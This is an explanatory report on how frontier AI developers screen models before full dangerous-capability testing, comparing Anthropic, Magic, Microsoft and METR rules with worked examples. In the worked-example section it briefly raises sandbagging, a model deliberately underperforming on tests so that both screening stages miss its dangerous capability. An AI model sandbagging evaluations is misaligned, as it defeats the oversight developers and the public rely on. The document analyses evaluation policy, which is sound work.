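# Preliminary screening before full dangerous-capability testing of frontier AI models

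## What a preliminary screening assessment decides

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, test them for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a destructive cyberattack. A full, in-depth assessment of these dangerous capabilities takes weeks and requires specialists, and large developers produce many models, some only slightly changed from the one before. Several companies therefore run a light check, or screen, first. If a model's results meet the screen's criterion, the company gives it a full assessment. Otherwise, the company can release the model without one.

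### Frameworks, thresholds and evaluations

A company sets the rules for both stages in its safety framework, a published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does about them. The non-profit METR introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies promised such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, so the exact wording matters more than it did in 2023.

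Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. (That version took effect in May 2025, and Anthropic (2026) released its successor in February 2026.) METR found that the dangers the frameworks most often include are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

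A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how close a model has come to such a threshold. Testers can rarely observe the dangerous act itself, for reasons of ethics and cost, so they use proxy tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says these tasks should give strong evidence of where the model stands relative to the threshold. For weapons and cyberattacks, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names three main methods: automated tests, red-teaming by experts who try to get harmful help from the model, and human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model.

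### Why a full assessment is expensive

Before anyone can test for a danger, someone has to work out how the harm would come about, which is called threat modelling. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as breaking a path to harm into separate steps that testers can measure. It suggests surveying experts on questions such as which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. Answering these questions takes specialists' time, but a company can do most of the work before training ends and reuse it later, so it doesn't have to repeat all of it for each new model.

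Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. A model that its developer has trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test, and the score will be weak evidence of what a determined user could get from it. For this reason, Anthropic promised to run its full assessments on models without the safety training that could hide a capability. At a minimum, it would fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. It would also consider what a realistic attacker could add with expert prompting or with scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a task in steps.

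Human uplift trials are slower still. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, ask for at least three groups of results: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their measure is a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it).

A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with its help. If people could not do the task without help, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. They also want enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Such a study can take months to plan, run and analyse.

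*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, estimates that comparisons on benchmarks (standardised, mostly automated tests) finish within days. Tests for a particular skill that is now a bottleneck for attackers take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulations of a whole attack, with human participants where the threat is misuse, are "extremely resource intensive" and may not be feasible for every model. Anthropic gave itself about a month for a full assessment and the decision that follows. These are all developers' own estimates, and the Forum expected automation to shorten some of these times, but the gap between the quickest and the most demanding tests is wide enough to explain why companies screen.

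### The two stages and the line between them

In a two-stage design, a company runs the less intensive test on every model in scope and the full assessment only on models whose results meet a criterion. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains that the company screens first because it builds and uses a wide range of models, many designed for speed and efficiency, and wants to inspect only those that warrant it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, models that developers expect to stay well below the frontier on general benchmarks "typically bypass" further assessment because the screening counts as enough evidence of lower risk.

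A capability threshold describes a dangerous level of capability, such as being able to give real help with a weapon. The screen uses a separate line, set where the company thinks the danger has become worth checking for, and it often measures something much broader, such as skill at science questions or programming. A score below the line therefore doesn't establish that a model lacks the dangerous capability. The company infers its absence from a simpler measurement, and the quality of that inference depends on the screening criterion. Frameworks use three kinds of criterion.

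**Advance over a reference model.** The company compares the new model with an earlier one, the reference model, and orders a full assessment if the new model is better by more than a set amount. The reasoning is that if the reference model was safe by a comfortable margin, a slightly better one probably is too. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked this way and measured the advance partly in effective compute, which expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. For example, if the new model performs as well as the reference model would have with four times the training compute, it has advanced fourfold.

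Whether a model goes to full assessment can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose the threshold is twice the reference model's performance, and each release improves on the last by 30%. If the reference is the last model that had a full assessment, the gains accumulate, and the third release goes to full assessment because it reaches 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2, times the reference. If the reference is always the previous release, no model ever reaches the threshold, however much the series improves overall. A comparison can also fail when a model gains a new kind of ability. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model able to operate a computer, for example, may need separate examination even if it looks weaker than its predecessor on the usual benchmarks.

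A developer can use **an absolute score on benchmarks** as the threshold, which requires no comparison with an earlier model. Magic, a company that develops coding models, chose 50% accuracy on a programming benchmark as the point at which it would introduce a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations, and Microsoft screens on benchmarks of general abilities. A fixed score is easy for outsiders to understand, but it becomes less useful once the best models all score near the maximum, because the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. A general benchmark can also miss specialised capabilities. The Forum describes a related rule under which models below a minimum amount of training compute skip assessment, with an exception for models with specialised capabilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Without the exception, a small specialised model would not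 be assessed in the one field where it might be dangerous.

The company can assign the model **a category based on its intended use**, which determines how much testing it gets. NVIDIA's framework, as METR summarises it, considers intended use along with capability and autonomy. Used alone, intended use takes the least work to apply, since nobody has to run the model. It is also the criterion least related to the danger, because a malicious user won't follow the developer's plans for the model.

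### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer produces 20 models in a year, and 2 of them have a dangerous capability. The screen catches 80% of dangerous models, and the full assessment catches 90% of the dangerous models that reach it. The developer finds a dangerous model only if both stages catch it, so the combined detection rate is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

A screen costs 1 unit and a full assessment costs 50. If the screen flags 6 of the 20 models for full assessment, the developer pays 20 × 1 + 6 × 50 = 320 units, compared with 20 × 50 = 1,000 for fully assessing all 20. The table also includes a looser screen, which flags 12 models and catches 95% of the dangerous ones.

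| Approach (all figures invented) | Cost in units | Share of dangerous models found | Average number found, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict screen, 6 full assessments | 320 | 72% | 1.44 |
| Looser screen, 12 full assessments | 620 | 85.5% | 1.71 |
| Full assessment of all 20 | 1,000 | 90% | 1.80 |

The strict screen saves about two-thirds of the cost of testing every model. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on the harm from unknowingly releasing a dangerous model, which the table doesn't include. Moving from the strict screen to the looser one costs 300 more units and finds 0.27 more dangerous models on average, or roughly 1,100 units per additional model found. Testing everything costs another 380 units and finds only 0.09 more, or roughly 4,200 units per additional model. On these numbers, a developer that puts the harm from releasing one dangerous model above 4,200 units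 should test everything, and one that puts it between 1,100 and 4,200 should use the looser screen. The Frontier Model Forum and Vaccaro and colleagues both hold that missing a dangerous capability is worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to err towards sending more models on to full testing.

The screen also limits the combined rate. With the strict screen, even a perfect full assessment would raise that rate only from 72% to 80%, because better elicitation and better experts improve the results only for the 6 models that go forward, not for the other 14.

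Screening may lose less than the table suggests, however, because the 90% in the bottom row assumes that a full assessment would do as well on the models the screen misses as on the ones it catches. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, might fool both stages. In the extreme case where the full assessment would recognise none of the models that the screen misses, fully assessing every model would also find only 72%, despite using 680 more units than the strict screen. The loss from screening therefore depends on how often the two kinds of test miss the same models.

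### Why a missed model leaves no trace

A missed model is one that has a dangerous capability but scores below the screen's threshold, so it never gets a full assessment. In the example, this happens 0.4 times a year on average, or twice every five years. The developer cannot identify missed models from its test records.

At the end of the year the developer has 20 screening results and 6 full assessments. From the 6 assessments it can work out how often the screen raised a false alarm. For the other 14 models it has only a low score, with nothing to check it against. Suppose that one of the 6 full assessments finds a dangerous capability. That result is compatible with a screen that catches 80% of dangerous models and with one that catches 40%, since nobody knows how many of the 20 models were dangerous. The worse screen will tend to produce the more reassuring record, because fewer dangerous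 models reach full assessment, where they could be identified.

If the full assessment contains an error, critics can reread the tasks, scores and reasoning in its report and dispute them. There may be no such report for a model that the screen rules out. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, "no further testing is necessary" for a model that did not meet the criterion.

The developer could find out by giving full assessments to some of the models that the screen cleared. Vaccaro and colleagues propose something close to this for human uplift trials. They would fit a formula to past trials,

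U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

in which each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark and each β is the weight that the earlier data give to it. The formula would then forecast the uplift from a new model version using benchmark scores alone. Researchers would keep the human trials for versions whose forecast passed a preset level, and for spot checks.

Spot checks are informative only if the developer does many of them. Suppose one of the 14 cleared models in the example is dangerous and the developer picks 3 of them at random. The chance of picking the dangerous one is 3 in 14, and the full assessment would then recognise it 90% of the time, so the overall chance of catching it is about 19%. The check costs 150 units, which adds nearly half to the cost of the whole year's testing. Checking all 14 would cost 700 and bring the total to 1,020, more than the developer would have paid with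 no screen at all. After release, an outside tester or a criminal may discover what a missed model can do, but by then the screen has failed.

An outsider therefore cannot judge a screen by the developer's count of dangerous models found, and has to start with the wording of the framework. The most important questions are what criteria allow a model to skip a full assessment, who applies them, and how much less a company can test while still complying with the framework.

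## 2023 to 2024: from testing at fixed intervals to Anthropic's preliminary assessment

The first safety frameworks had no separate screen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised to test for dangerous capabilities whenever a model had advanced by a fixed amount, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a test every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed schedule. Its new policy introduced a screen, the "preliminary assessment", to determine whether a model needed a full "comprehensive assessment".

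### Fixed steps in the first three frameworks

METR reported in August 2024 that, of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments, only these three had already published a detailed framework. Anthropic published the first, version 1.0, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Under it, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without a larger training run. For the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic described this as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve".

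Testing at fixed intervals was a response to the risk that a model could pass a danger point between tests, which can happen because developers train models in discrete sizes and a serious test takes a long time. Anthropic therefore planned a safety buffer of 6x, so that a model would trigger an alarm at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the company expected real danger.

If D is the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, the worst case is a model that scores just below the alarm, at D/6, and continues training. The next test comes when effective compute has grown fourfold, to 4 × D/6, or two-thirds of D. The model now triggers the alarm while still a factor of 1.5 below D, and Anthropic pauses training unless the stronger safeguards are ready. The fourfold interval was safe only if the alarm was more than a factor of four below D. If the alarm were really only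 a factor of three below, the next test would come at 4/3 of D, when the model was already dangerous.

OpenAI chose a smaller interval between tests in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. According to the company's summary, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would evaluate all its frontier models, including "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs".

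The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in 2024, had the largest step between tests and the weakest commitment. The company was "aiming to" evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also intended to design early-warning tests with an "adequate" buffer, but gave no figure. By the arithmetic above, a 6x step needs a buffer of more than 6x. A training run that raised effective compute 64-fold would have included six tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

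Outside a large training run, Anthropic's three-month rule would usually have required testing before its compute rule did. Fourfold growth in effective compute over three months is equivalent to 256-fold growth over a year, and Anthropic later estimated the average rate at about 35-fold a year.

Version 1.0 already allowed a form of screening. Under the heading "progressive difficulty", Anthropic said it might start with a simple multiple-choice test for a given risk and run the thorough evaluation only if the model did well. That test would have addressed the risk itself, at every interval. The 2024 screen measured how much a model had improved on an earlier one, which is less directly related to the danger.

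### Training compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed in 2024 that regulators use training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, as a first filter. Models above a set amount would get closer scrutiny. This filter takes very little work to apply because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, without running any tests. Underperformance by the model also cannot lower the figure.

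If a regulator kept a compute threshold fixed, increasingly capable models would fall below it, because the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. Anthropic's policy cites an estimate that better algorithms make language-model training about 2.8 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model's performance two years later with about one-eighth of the original compute (2.8 × 2.8 ≈ 7.8).

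Effective compute corrects for this because it is based on performance. But the developer loses most of raw compute's advantages, because it has to run tests on the model, choose which ones count, and rely on the model performing as well as it can. All three companies still chose effective compute, which seems the better choice for a company that wants to know about its own models.

### What Anthropic said went wrong

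When Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, it reported four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

The first was that the company completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended. It said that its teams had used the time to improve their elicitation. The delay makes little difference to safety, but it shows how a fixed deadline can make a test worse, since the easiest way to finish on time is to stop looking for better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

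The second shortfall was in elicitation. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts. These techniques can change a result a great deal. For example, if a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An attacker who made ten attempts and could recognise a working answer would get the higher rate.

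Anthropic nevertheless thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Zach Stein-Perlman, who was comparing AI companies' commitments, did not believe this. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), he quoted Anthropic's own evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, in which the evaluators expected that they had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the new policy, replied in the comments that under-elicitation had been significant, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across one.

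Stein-Perlman agreed that the models of the day were unlikely to have crossed a threshold. But the employee's defence holds only while models remain far from the thresholds, and it requires some idea of how far away they are. The third shortfall was that, in one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the 6x buffer. Anthropic could not yet make such predictions confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. This seems the most serious of the four shortfalls, because the whole argument for testing at 4x intervals depended on the buffer.

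The last shortfall concerned the tests for autonomy. Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in version 1.0 with others that it considered better, although on one reading, the policy required it to amend the text first. Stein-Perlman initially accused the company of misdescribing its own threshold, but withdrew the accusation after another reader checked the wording. That reader still criticized the original test, which had only five tasks and an alarm threshold of 50%. A model that could pass exactly half of all tasks of that type would have about a 50% chance of passing two or fewer of the five, which would not trigger the alarm.

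Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize testing often over testing thoroughly and improving their methods. In version 1.0, it had suggested that more dangerous models might need more frequent testing, at every 2x increase in effective compute.

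Stein-Perlman thought a six-month interval between tests was fine for the time being. He expected to be uncomfortable with it once models came closer to being dangerous, because a company might then release a model based on tests it had run on an earlier one months before. At that point he would prefer tests on the final model before release, though he conceded that these delay the release and give companies a reason to rush the testing.

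### The preliminary assessment, clause by clause

The screening rule is section 3.1 of version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic kept its wording through version 2.2, from May 2025. Version 2.1 added a capability threshold for weapons development and split the one for AI research in two, and version 2.2 narrowed the list of insiders the company promised to protect its models against. The rule stayed in force until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

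The preliminary assessment checks whether a model is "notably more capable than the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". Because the comparison is with that model rather than the previous release, small gains add up over several releases until they trigger a new full assessment. For example, if Anthropic fully assesses model A and then releases three more models, each with three times the effective compute of the one before, the third has 27 times the effective compute of model A.

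| Model | Compared with A | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last fully assessed model | Result under Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3x | 3x | 3x | No full assessment |
| C | 9x | 3x | 9x | Full assessment |
| D | 27x | 3x | 3x | No full assessment |

C gets a full assessment because it is 9x beyond A. D is 27x beyond A but does not get one, because it is compared with C, the new reference model. So on this measure, any model that does not get a full assessment is less than 4x beyond one that did.

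However, if C was only just below a capability threshold, a further 3x may be enough to cross it. Anthropic addressed this in a footnote that allows but does not require the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who implements and interprets the policy, to limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards are in place.

A model counts as notably more capable if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it performs better on automated tests "in risk-relevant domains" by 4x or more in effective compute. Anthropic planned to measure this during pretraining, the long first phase of training, on "a weighted aggregation of datasets relevant to our Capability Thresholds", and gave coding and science as examples. It didn't specify the datasets or the weights.

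The weight given to each field can determine whether a model needs a full assessment. For example, a model might improve tenfold in science and only 1.2-fold in coding. If the company weights the two equally and takes their geometric mean, the combined advance is √(10 × 1.2), or about 3.5x, and the model needs no full assessment. If science counts for two-thirds, the combined advance is about 4.9x and the model needs one. The policy does not prescribe this or any other way of averaging. With any single average, slow progress in one field can hide fast progress in another, and a threshold for biological weapons concerns only some of the fields.

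Small measurement errors can also change whether a model needs a full assessment. To calculate effective compute, a developer needs a trend that shows how scores rise with training compute. If scores on the combined test rise by 5 points with each doubling, a model that gains 10 points has advanced 4x and needs a full assessment, while one that gains 9 points has advanced about 3.5x and does not. Stein-Perlman, writing about another part of the policy, made the related point that nobody observes effective compute directly and that inferring it from benchmarks is noisy. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said that it might replace the metric with another "in a similar spirit".

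The second criterion covers improvements made after pretraining. A model meets it when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better prompting and scaffolding, have accumulated. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of such improvements. The rule is crude, but it is the hardest part of the screen to get wrong because it requires only a date. It applies to both new and existing models, so a model already on sale can become due for a full assessment because people have found better ways to use it.

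The six-month limit is also the same whether progress is slow or fast. If a developer makes a large advance in the training that follows pretraining, the first criterion may not register it, and the second will not take effect until the six months have passed. The two gaps can also add up. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training improvements were worth a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.7 in six months, so a model just under both limits could be 4 × 1.7, or nearly 7 times, beyond its reference model. That exceeds the 6x buffer of version 1.0, whereas the same calculation with three months gives 5.3. Version 2.0 dropped the numerical buffer because Anthropic did not think the science of evaluations was mature enough to set one.

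The Responsible Scaling Officer may also order a full assessment of a model that meets neither criterion, but the clause does not let the officer exempt a model that meets either one. No other part of the rule could lead to a full assessment of a model with an unusual new ability but unremarkable average performance. This happens only if the officer knows about the ability and decides to act. The policy requires no further testing of any other model that meets neither criterion.

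### The full assessment and its paperwork

A model that meets the standard goes on to a much more demanding examination, in which Anthropic must show that the model is unlikely to reach any capability threshold without surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. The policy sets four criteria for this.

1. **Threat models.** The company must make a compelling case that it has identified the most likely and most consequential routes to harm, and that it has left no substantial one untested.
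2. **Evaluations.** Its tests must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Anthropic must also explain the results and check that they reflect the model's abilities and not a fault in the test.
3. **Elicitation.** Researchers must be unable to get sufficiently useful results from the model even with resources that allow them to extrapolate to a realistic attacker. They have to assume that someone may bypass the model's safeguards or steal it.
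4. **Forecasting.** The company must estimate, informally, how likely further training and elicitation are to improve the results before the next full assessment.

Anthropic left the choice of tests open. It argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A critic from the non-profit SaferAI called the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one. Stein-Perlman agreed that it was vaguer, but doubted that the old thresholds had been very precise.

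In a full assessment, the company must show that the model is below the threshold. If it cannot, it must treat the model as having crossed the threshold and adopt the stronger safeguards. The preliminary screen has the opposite default. A model that shows no large advance skips the full assessment, so a doubtful screening result leads to less testing.

The paperwork differs in the same way. After a full assessment, Anthropic compiles a Capability Report that sets out the findings and argues that the model is far enough from the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Before releasing the model, they must share the report and any feedback on it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The company also promised to publish a summary at release. Stein-Perlman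 thought the procedure amounted to little more than a decision by those two people, and he wanted strong third-party audits.

The policy does not require Anthropic to record the screen's effective-compute figure, the tests behind it, which reference model it used or who made the comparison. The Capability Report covers only the full assessment. Anthropic promised model cards, the public descriptions that accompany a release, for "significant new models". These include evaluations, but Anthropic did not promise to include the result of the screen. It could still choose to publish results for a model below the standard, as it did in 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1.

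This makes the screen hard to check. Anthropic promised to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. A reviewer could confirm from a Capability Report that a full assessment had taken place, but would need to know whether the model had advanced by 1.5x or 3.9x to confirm that Anthropic had been right to skip one. Anthropic did not have to keep that figure.

### How long a 4x advance takes

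How often the first criterion would lead to a full assessment depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^(m/12) in m months. Setting this equal to 4 and solving for m gives

m = 12 × ln 4 / ln g.

Anthropic's policy contains figures that can go into the formula, although the company used them to define a dramatic acceleration of AI research. It put the growth of training compute for frontier models at 4.2x a year and the gain from better algorithms at 2.8x, which multiply to 11.8x. Including its informal estimate of 3x for post-training improvements brings the total to about 35x. The table adds three illustrative rates.

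| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Months to reach 4x | Criterion met first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | Illustrative, slow | 7.6 | Six months |
| 11.8x | Anthropic's figures without post-training | 6.7 | Six months |
| 15x | Illustrative, medium | 6.1 | Six months |
| 30x | Illustrative, fast | 4.9 | 4x |
| 35x | Anthropic's figures with post-training | 4.7 | 4x |

The two criteria are met at the same time if compute grows 16x a year, since 4 × 4 = 16. If growth is slower, the time criterion is met first, and the screen works much like the old fixed schedule with a longer interval. The compute criterion is met first only if growth is faster than 16x a year.

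The 11.8x rate fits the policy best, because Anthropic defined the 4x advance as an improvement from a pretrained model and used the six-month limit to cover later improvements. At that rate, a developer whose models followed the average would usually reach the six-month limit before the 4x threshold. The compute criterion would then matter mainly for sudden jumps, such as a new model generation that arrives soon after the last full assessment.

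All of these rates are uncertain. The compute figure is an average for frontier models across the industry from about 2018 to May 2024, but a single company's models advance in uneven jumps. The figure for algorithms describes language models in general, while Anthropic's test used datasets it chose itself, on which progress could be faster or slower. The 3x for post-training is the weakest of the three. Stein-Perlman thought it might be too high, and that growth on the relevant tasks might fall short of 35x a year in the near term. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it gives a typical interval and cannot predict when a particular model will need a full assessment.

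### The dispute over "routinely"

Stein-Perlman objected that the calendar criterion does not guarantee a full assessment every six months. Anthropic determines whether six months have passed during the preliminary assessment, and the policy sets no interval between preliminary assessments. Earlier in the section, Anthropic promises to test models "routinely" but to run preliminary assessments "as needed". Version 1.0 had promised a test every three months, and Stein-Perlman wanted an equally plain promise for six.

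The employee from the Alignment Stress-Testing team found this contradictory. The employee read the policy as already committing Anthropic to a full assessment at least every six months, and so thought Stein-Perlman was asking for something he had just described.

Stein-Perlman answered with an example in which "routinely" means once every two months. Anthropic might run a preliminary assessment 5.5 months after the last full one and find that neither criterion applies. The company would then not learn that a full assessment was due until the next preliminary assessment, at 7.5 months. In general, the start of a full assessment can be delayed by as much as the time between two preliminary assessments.

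This is a correct reading of the text, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what Anthropic would do, because nobody needs to run a test to know that six months have passed. Anthropic also said in the policy that a full assessment should "ideally" end within about a month of a model meeting the standard, which counts against such a long delay. A model meets the calendar criterion at six months whether or not anyone has checked, so the assessment should end at about seven months. In Stein-Perlman's example, it would not have begun by then. But "ideally" makes this an aim, so Anthropic could miss it without breaking its policy.

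Another participant in the discussion defended part of the change. Version 1.0 seemed to require Anthropic to finish each round of tests within three months of finishing the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a thorough round will take. This difficulty had presumably caused the three-day delay. The new rule set when a full assessment should start. The commenter noted that Anthropic therefore could not quite claim to complete one every six months.

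Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic surely intended to wait no longer than six months. He was more bothered that he could not tell readers, when comparing companies, that Anthropic had clearly committed to this. He also judged the policy by whether it would be good enough for other developers to adopt, and a less careful company could exploit vague wording much more. He invited the employee to state the six-month commitment directly. Version 2.2, which Anthropic issued seven months later, still contained the promise to "routinely test models".

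## 2024 to 2026: screening by general benchmarks and by product category

Anthropic's screen compared each new model with an earlier Anthropic model that had been fully assessed. A company that has never run a full assessment has no such model. METR lists Magic, G42 and Microsoft among the companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models, and that promised intensive testing only once their models came close to the frontier. For their screens, Magic and Microsoft chose benchmarks of broad skills such as coding and reasoning. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and publishes models for many industries, sorts its models by type of product.

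### Magic's coding benchmark

Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* dates from 2024 at the latest, since METR cited it in that year's edition of its survey. The policy screens models with LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. If a model scores above 50% at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to the policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. If the evaluations are not ready by then, Magic promises to halt development until they are.

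The 50% trigger works only once. It determines when Magic sets up a testing programme, but not which later models the programme should cover. Magic partly fills this gap by separately promising to evaluate any model that exceeds the current frontier of coding performance before releasing it to the public.

When Magic chose its 50% threshold, that score was close to the best that models could achieve. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that are behind the leaders, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on problems from April and May 2024, with one attempt at each. Because the threshold is fixed and other companies' models have improved, Magic would now have to prepare its evaluations while its own model was still well behind the best.

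LiveCodeBench's maintainers keep adding problems, but the clause doesn't specify which months' problems the developer should use. It also doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets. Both affect the score. Chance also matters when a single figure decides the outcome. On a test of 400 problems, a model with a 52% chance of solving each one will score 50% or less about 23% of the time.

Under METR's template, a developer may put off full testing only while its models score below set marks on every benchmark of general ability and every easy-to-run benchmark for a dangerous field, such as laboratory protocols or finding flaws in software. The models must also have had no special training on chemical or biological data. Missing any one of these conditions triggers full testing, so adding a benchmark can increase the number of models that must be fully tested but not reduce it. A model that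 wrote mediocre code but knew a great deal of virology could require full testing under METR's template but not under Magic's test, although a company that builds coding models is unlikely to produce one.

METR left the marks blank for each developer to fill in. It recommended setting them well below the scores of human experts and leading models, because simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". Under the template, once a model passes a mark, the developer runs a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months, much as Anthropic did.

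### Which models Microsoft screens

Microsoft calls its screen a "leading indicator assessment" and its full assessment a "deeper capability assessment". It published its framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models screened | Those that Microsoft was optimizing for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and any pretrained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that frontier-model laws cover, and models that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned |
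| Abilities tested | Six general ones | The same six |
| When the screen runs | Three points in development, then at least every six months | Four points in development, then at least every six months |
| What leads to a full assessment | "Frontier capabilities", defined in words | "Frontier capabilities", with no definition |
| When the full assessment is repeated | At least every six months | After a material change in the deployed model's risk profile |

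In 2025, the choice of models to screen depended mostly on Microsoft's intentions and expectations. The compute limit of 10²⁶ operations was a fallback, and Microsoft acknowledged that compute and performance were imperfectly correlated. The 2026 version replaced both rules with a reference to laws "such as" the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) and New York's RAISE Act.

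Outsiders can check the new scope more easily, because legal definitions are public and Microsoft can't change them by revising its forecasts. The new scope may also cover more large models, since the EU Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old limit. But the laws rely heavily on training compute, so they may miss a small model that is unusually capable because it was trained on a larger model's answers. In 2025 Microsoft would have had to screen such a model if it was meant to reach frontier capabilities. Under the 2026 text, Microsoft has to screen it only if a law covers the model or the fine-tuning rule applies.

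The EU Act may also make it harder to skip the full assessment than Microsoft's framework does. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, allows "lighter-touch" tests at chosen points in a model's life. As METR quotes it, the Code also requires a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market, so a company that has signed it could hardly rely on a low screening result alone to release a model in Europe.

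Under a new fine-tuning rule, Microsoft screens a model, whether its own or another company's, if fine-tuning it took more than one-third of the compute used for the base model. If the base model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. When another company has not disclosed the figure for its model, Microsoft sets the threshold at one-third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is one-sixth of the threshold in this example.

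One-third of the original compute is a very large amount of fine-tuning. A developer could train a model on specialised biology data with far less, and the rule would not require a screen even if the model became much better at biology. Microsoft also doesn't specify whether successive rounds of fine-tuning count together. Three rounds at 20% each would total 60% of the base model's compute, yet no single round would exceed the limit.

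Microsoft applies a broader rule to deployed models that have already had a full assessment. It promises a new assessment after significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability, and sets no minimum amount of compute.

### The six abilities and the 70% rule

Microsoft's screen covers general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, long-context reasoning (working with very long texts), spatial understanding, advanced software engineering, and a combined category of autonomy, planning and tool use. Microsoft considers these precursors of dangerous capabilities. For example, a model that can't write software or carry out a plan is unlikely to run a serious cyberattack, so a low score is some evidence of safety.

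In 2025 Microsoft tracked three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. In 2026 it added loss of human control and harmful manipulation, which it defines as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour at scale. The screen still tests the same six abilities, none of which directly covers persuasion, so it has no obvious way to detect a model that has become much better at manipulating people but only slightly better at science or coding. The full assessment of the two new dangers is also incomplete, because Microsoft is still researching how to evaluate them and has set no risk levels for either.

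Microsoft does not name the benchmarks it uses, but it sets three requirements for them. Each must measure an advanced ability rather than an application such as predicting financial markets. Each must have enough questions to account for variation in a model's answers between runs. The best models must also typically score below 70% on each benchmark.

The 70% figure is used to choose benchmarks, and it excludes those that no longer distinguish between the best models. Scoring 70% does not by itself send a model to full assessment. The scores that METR collected for its template, all from 2024 models, show how the rule applies to some well-known benchmarks.

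| Benchmark | What it tests | Highest model score METR gives | Meets the 70% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 91.8% | No |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 91.0% | No |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 76.6% | No |
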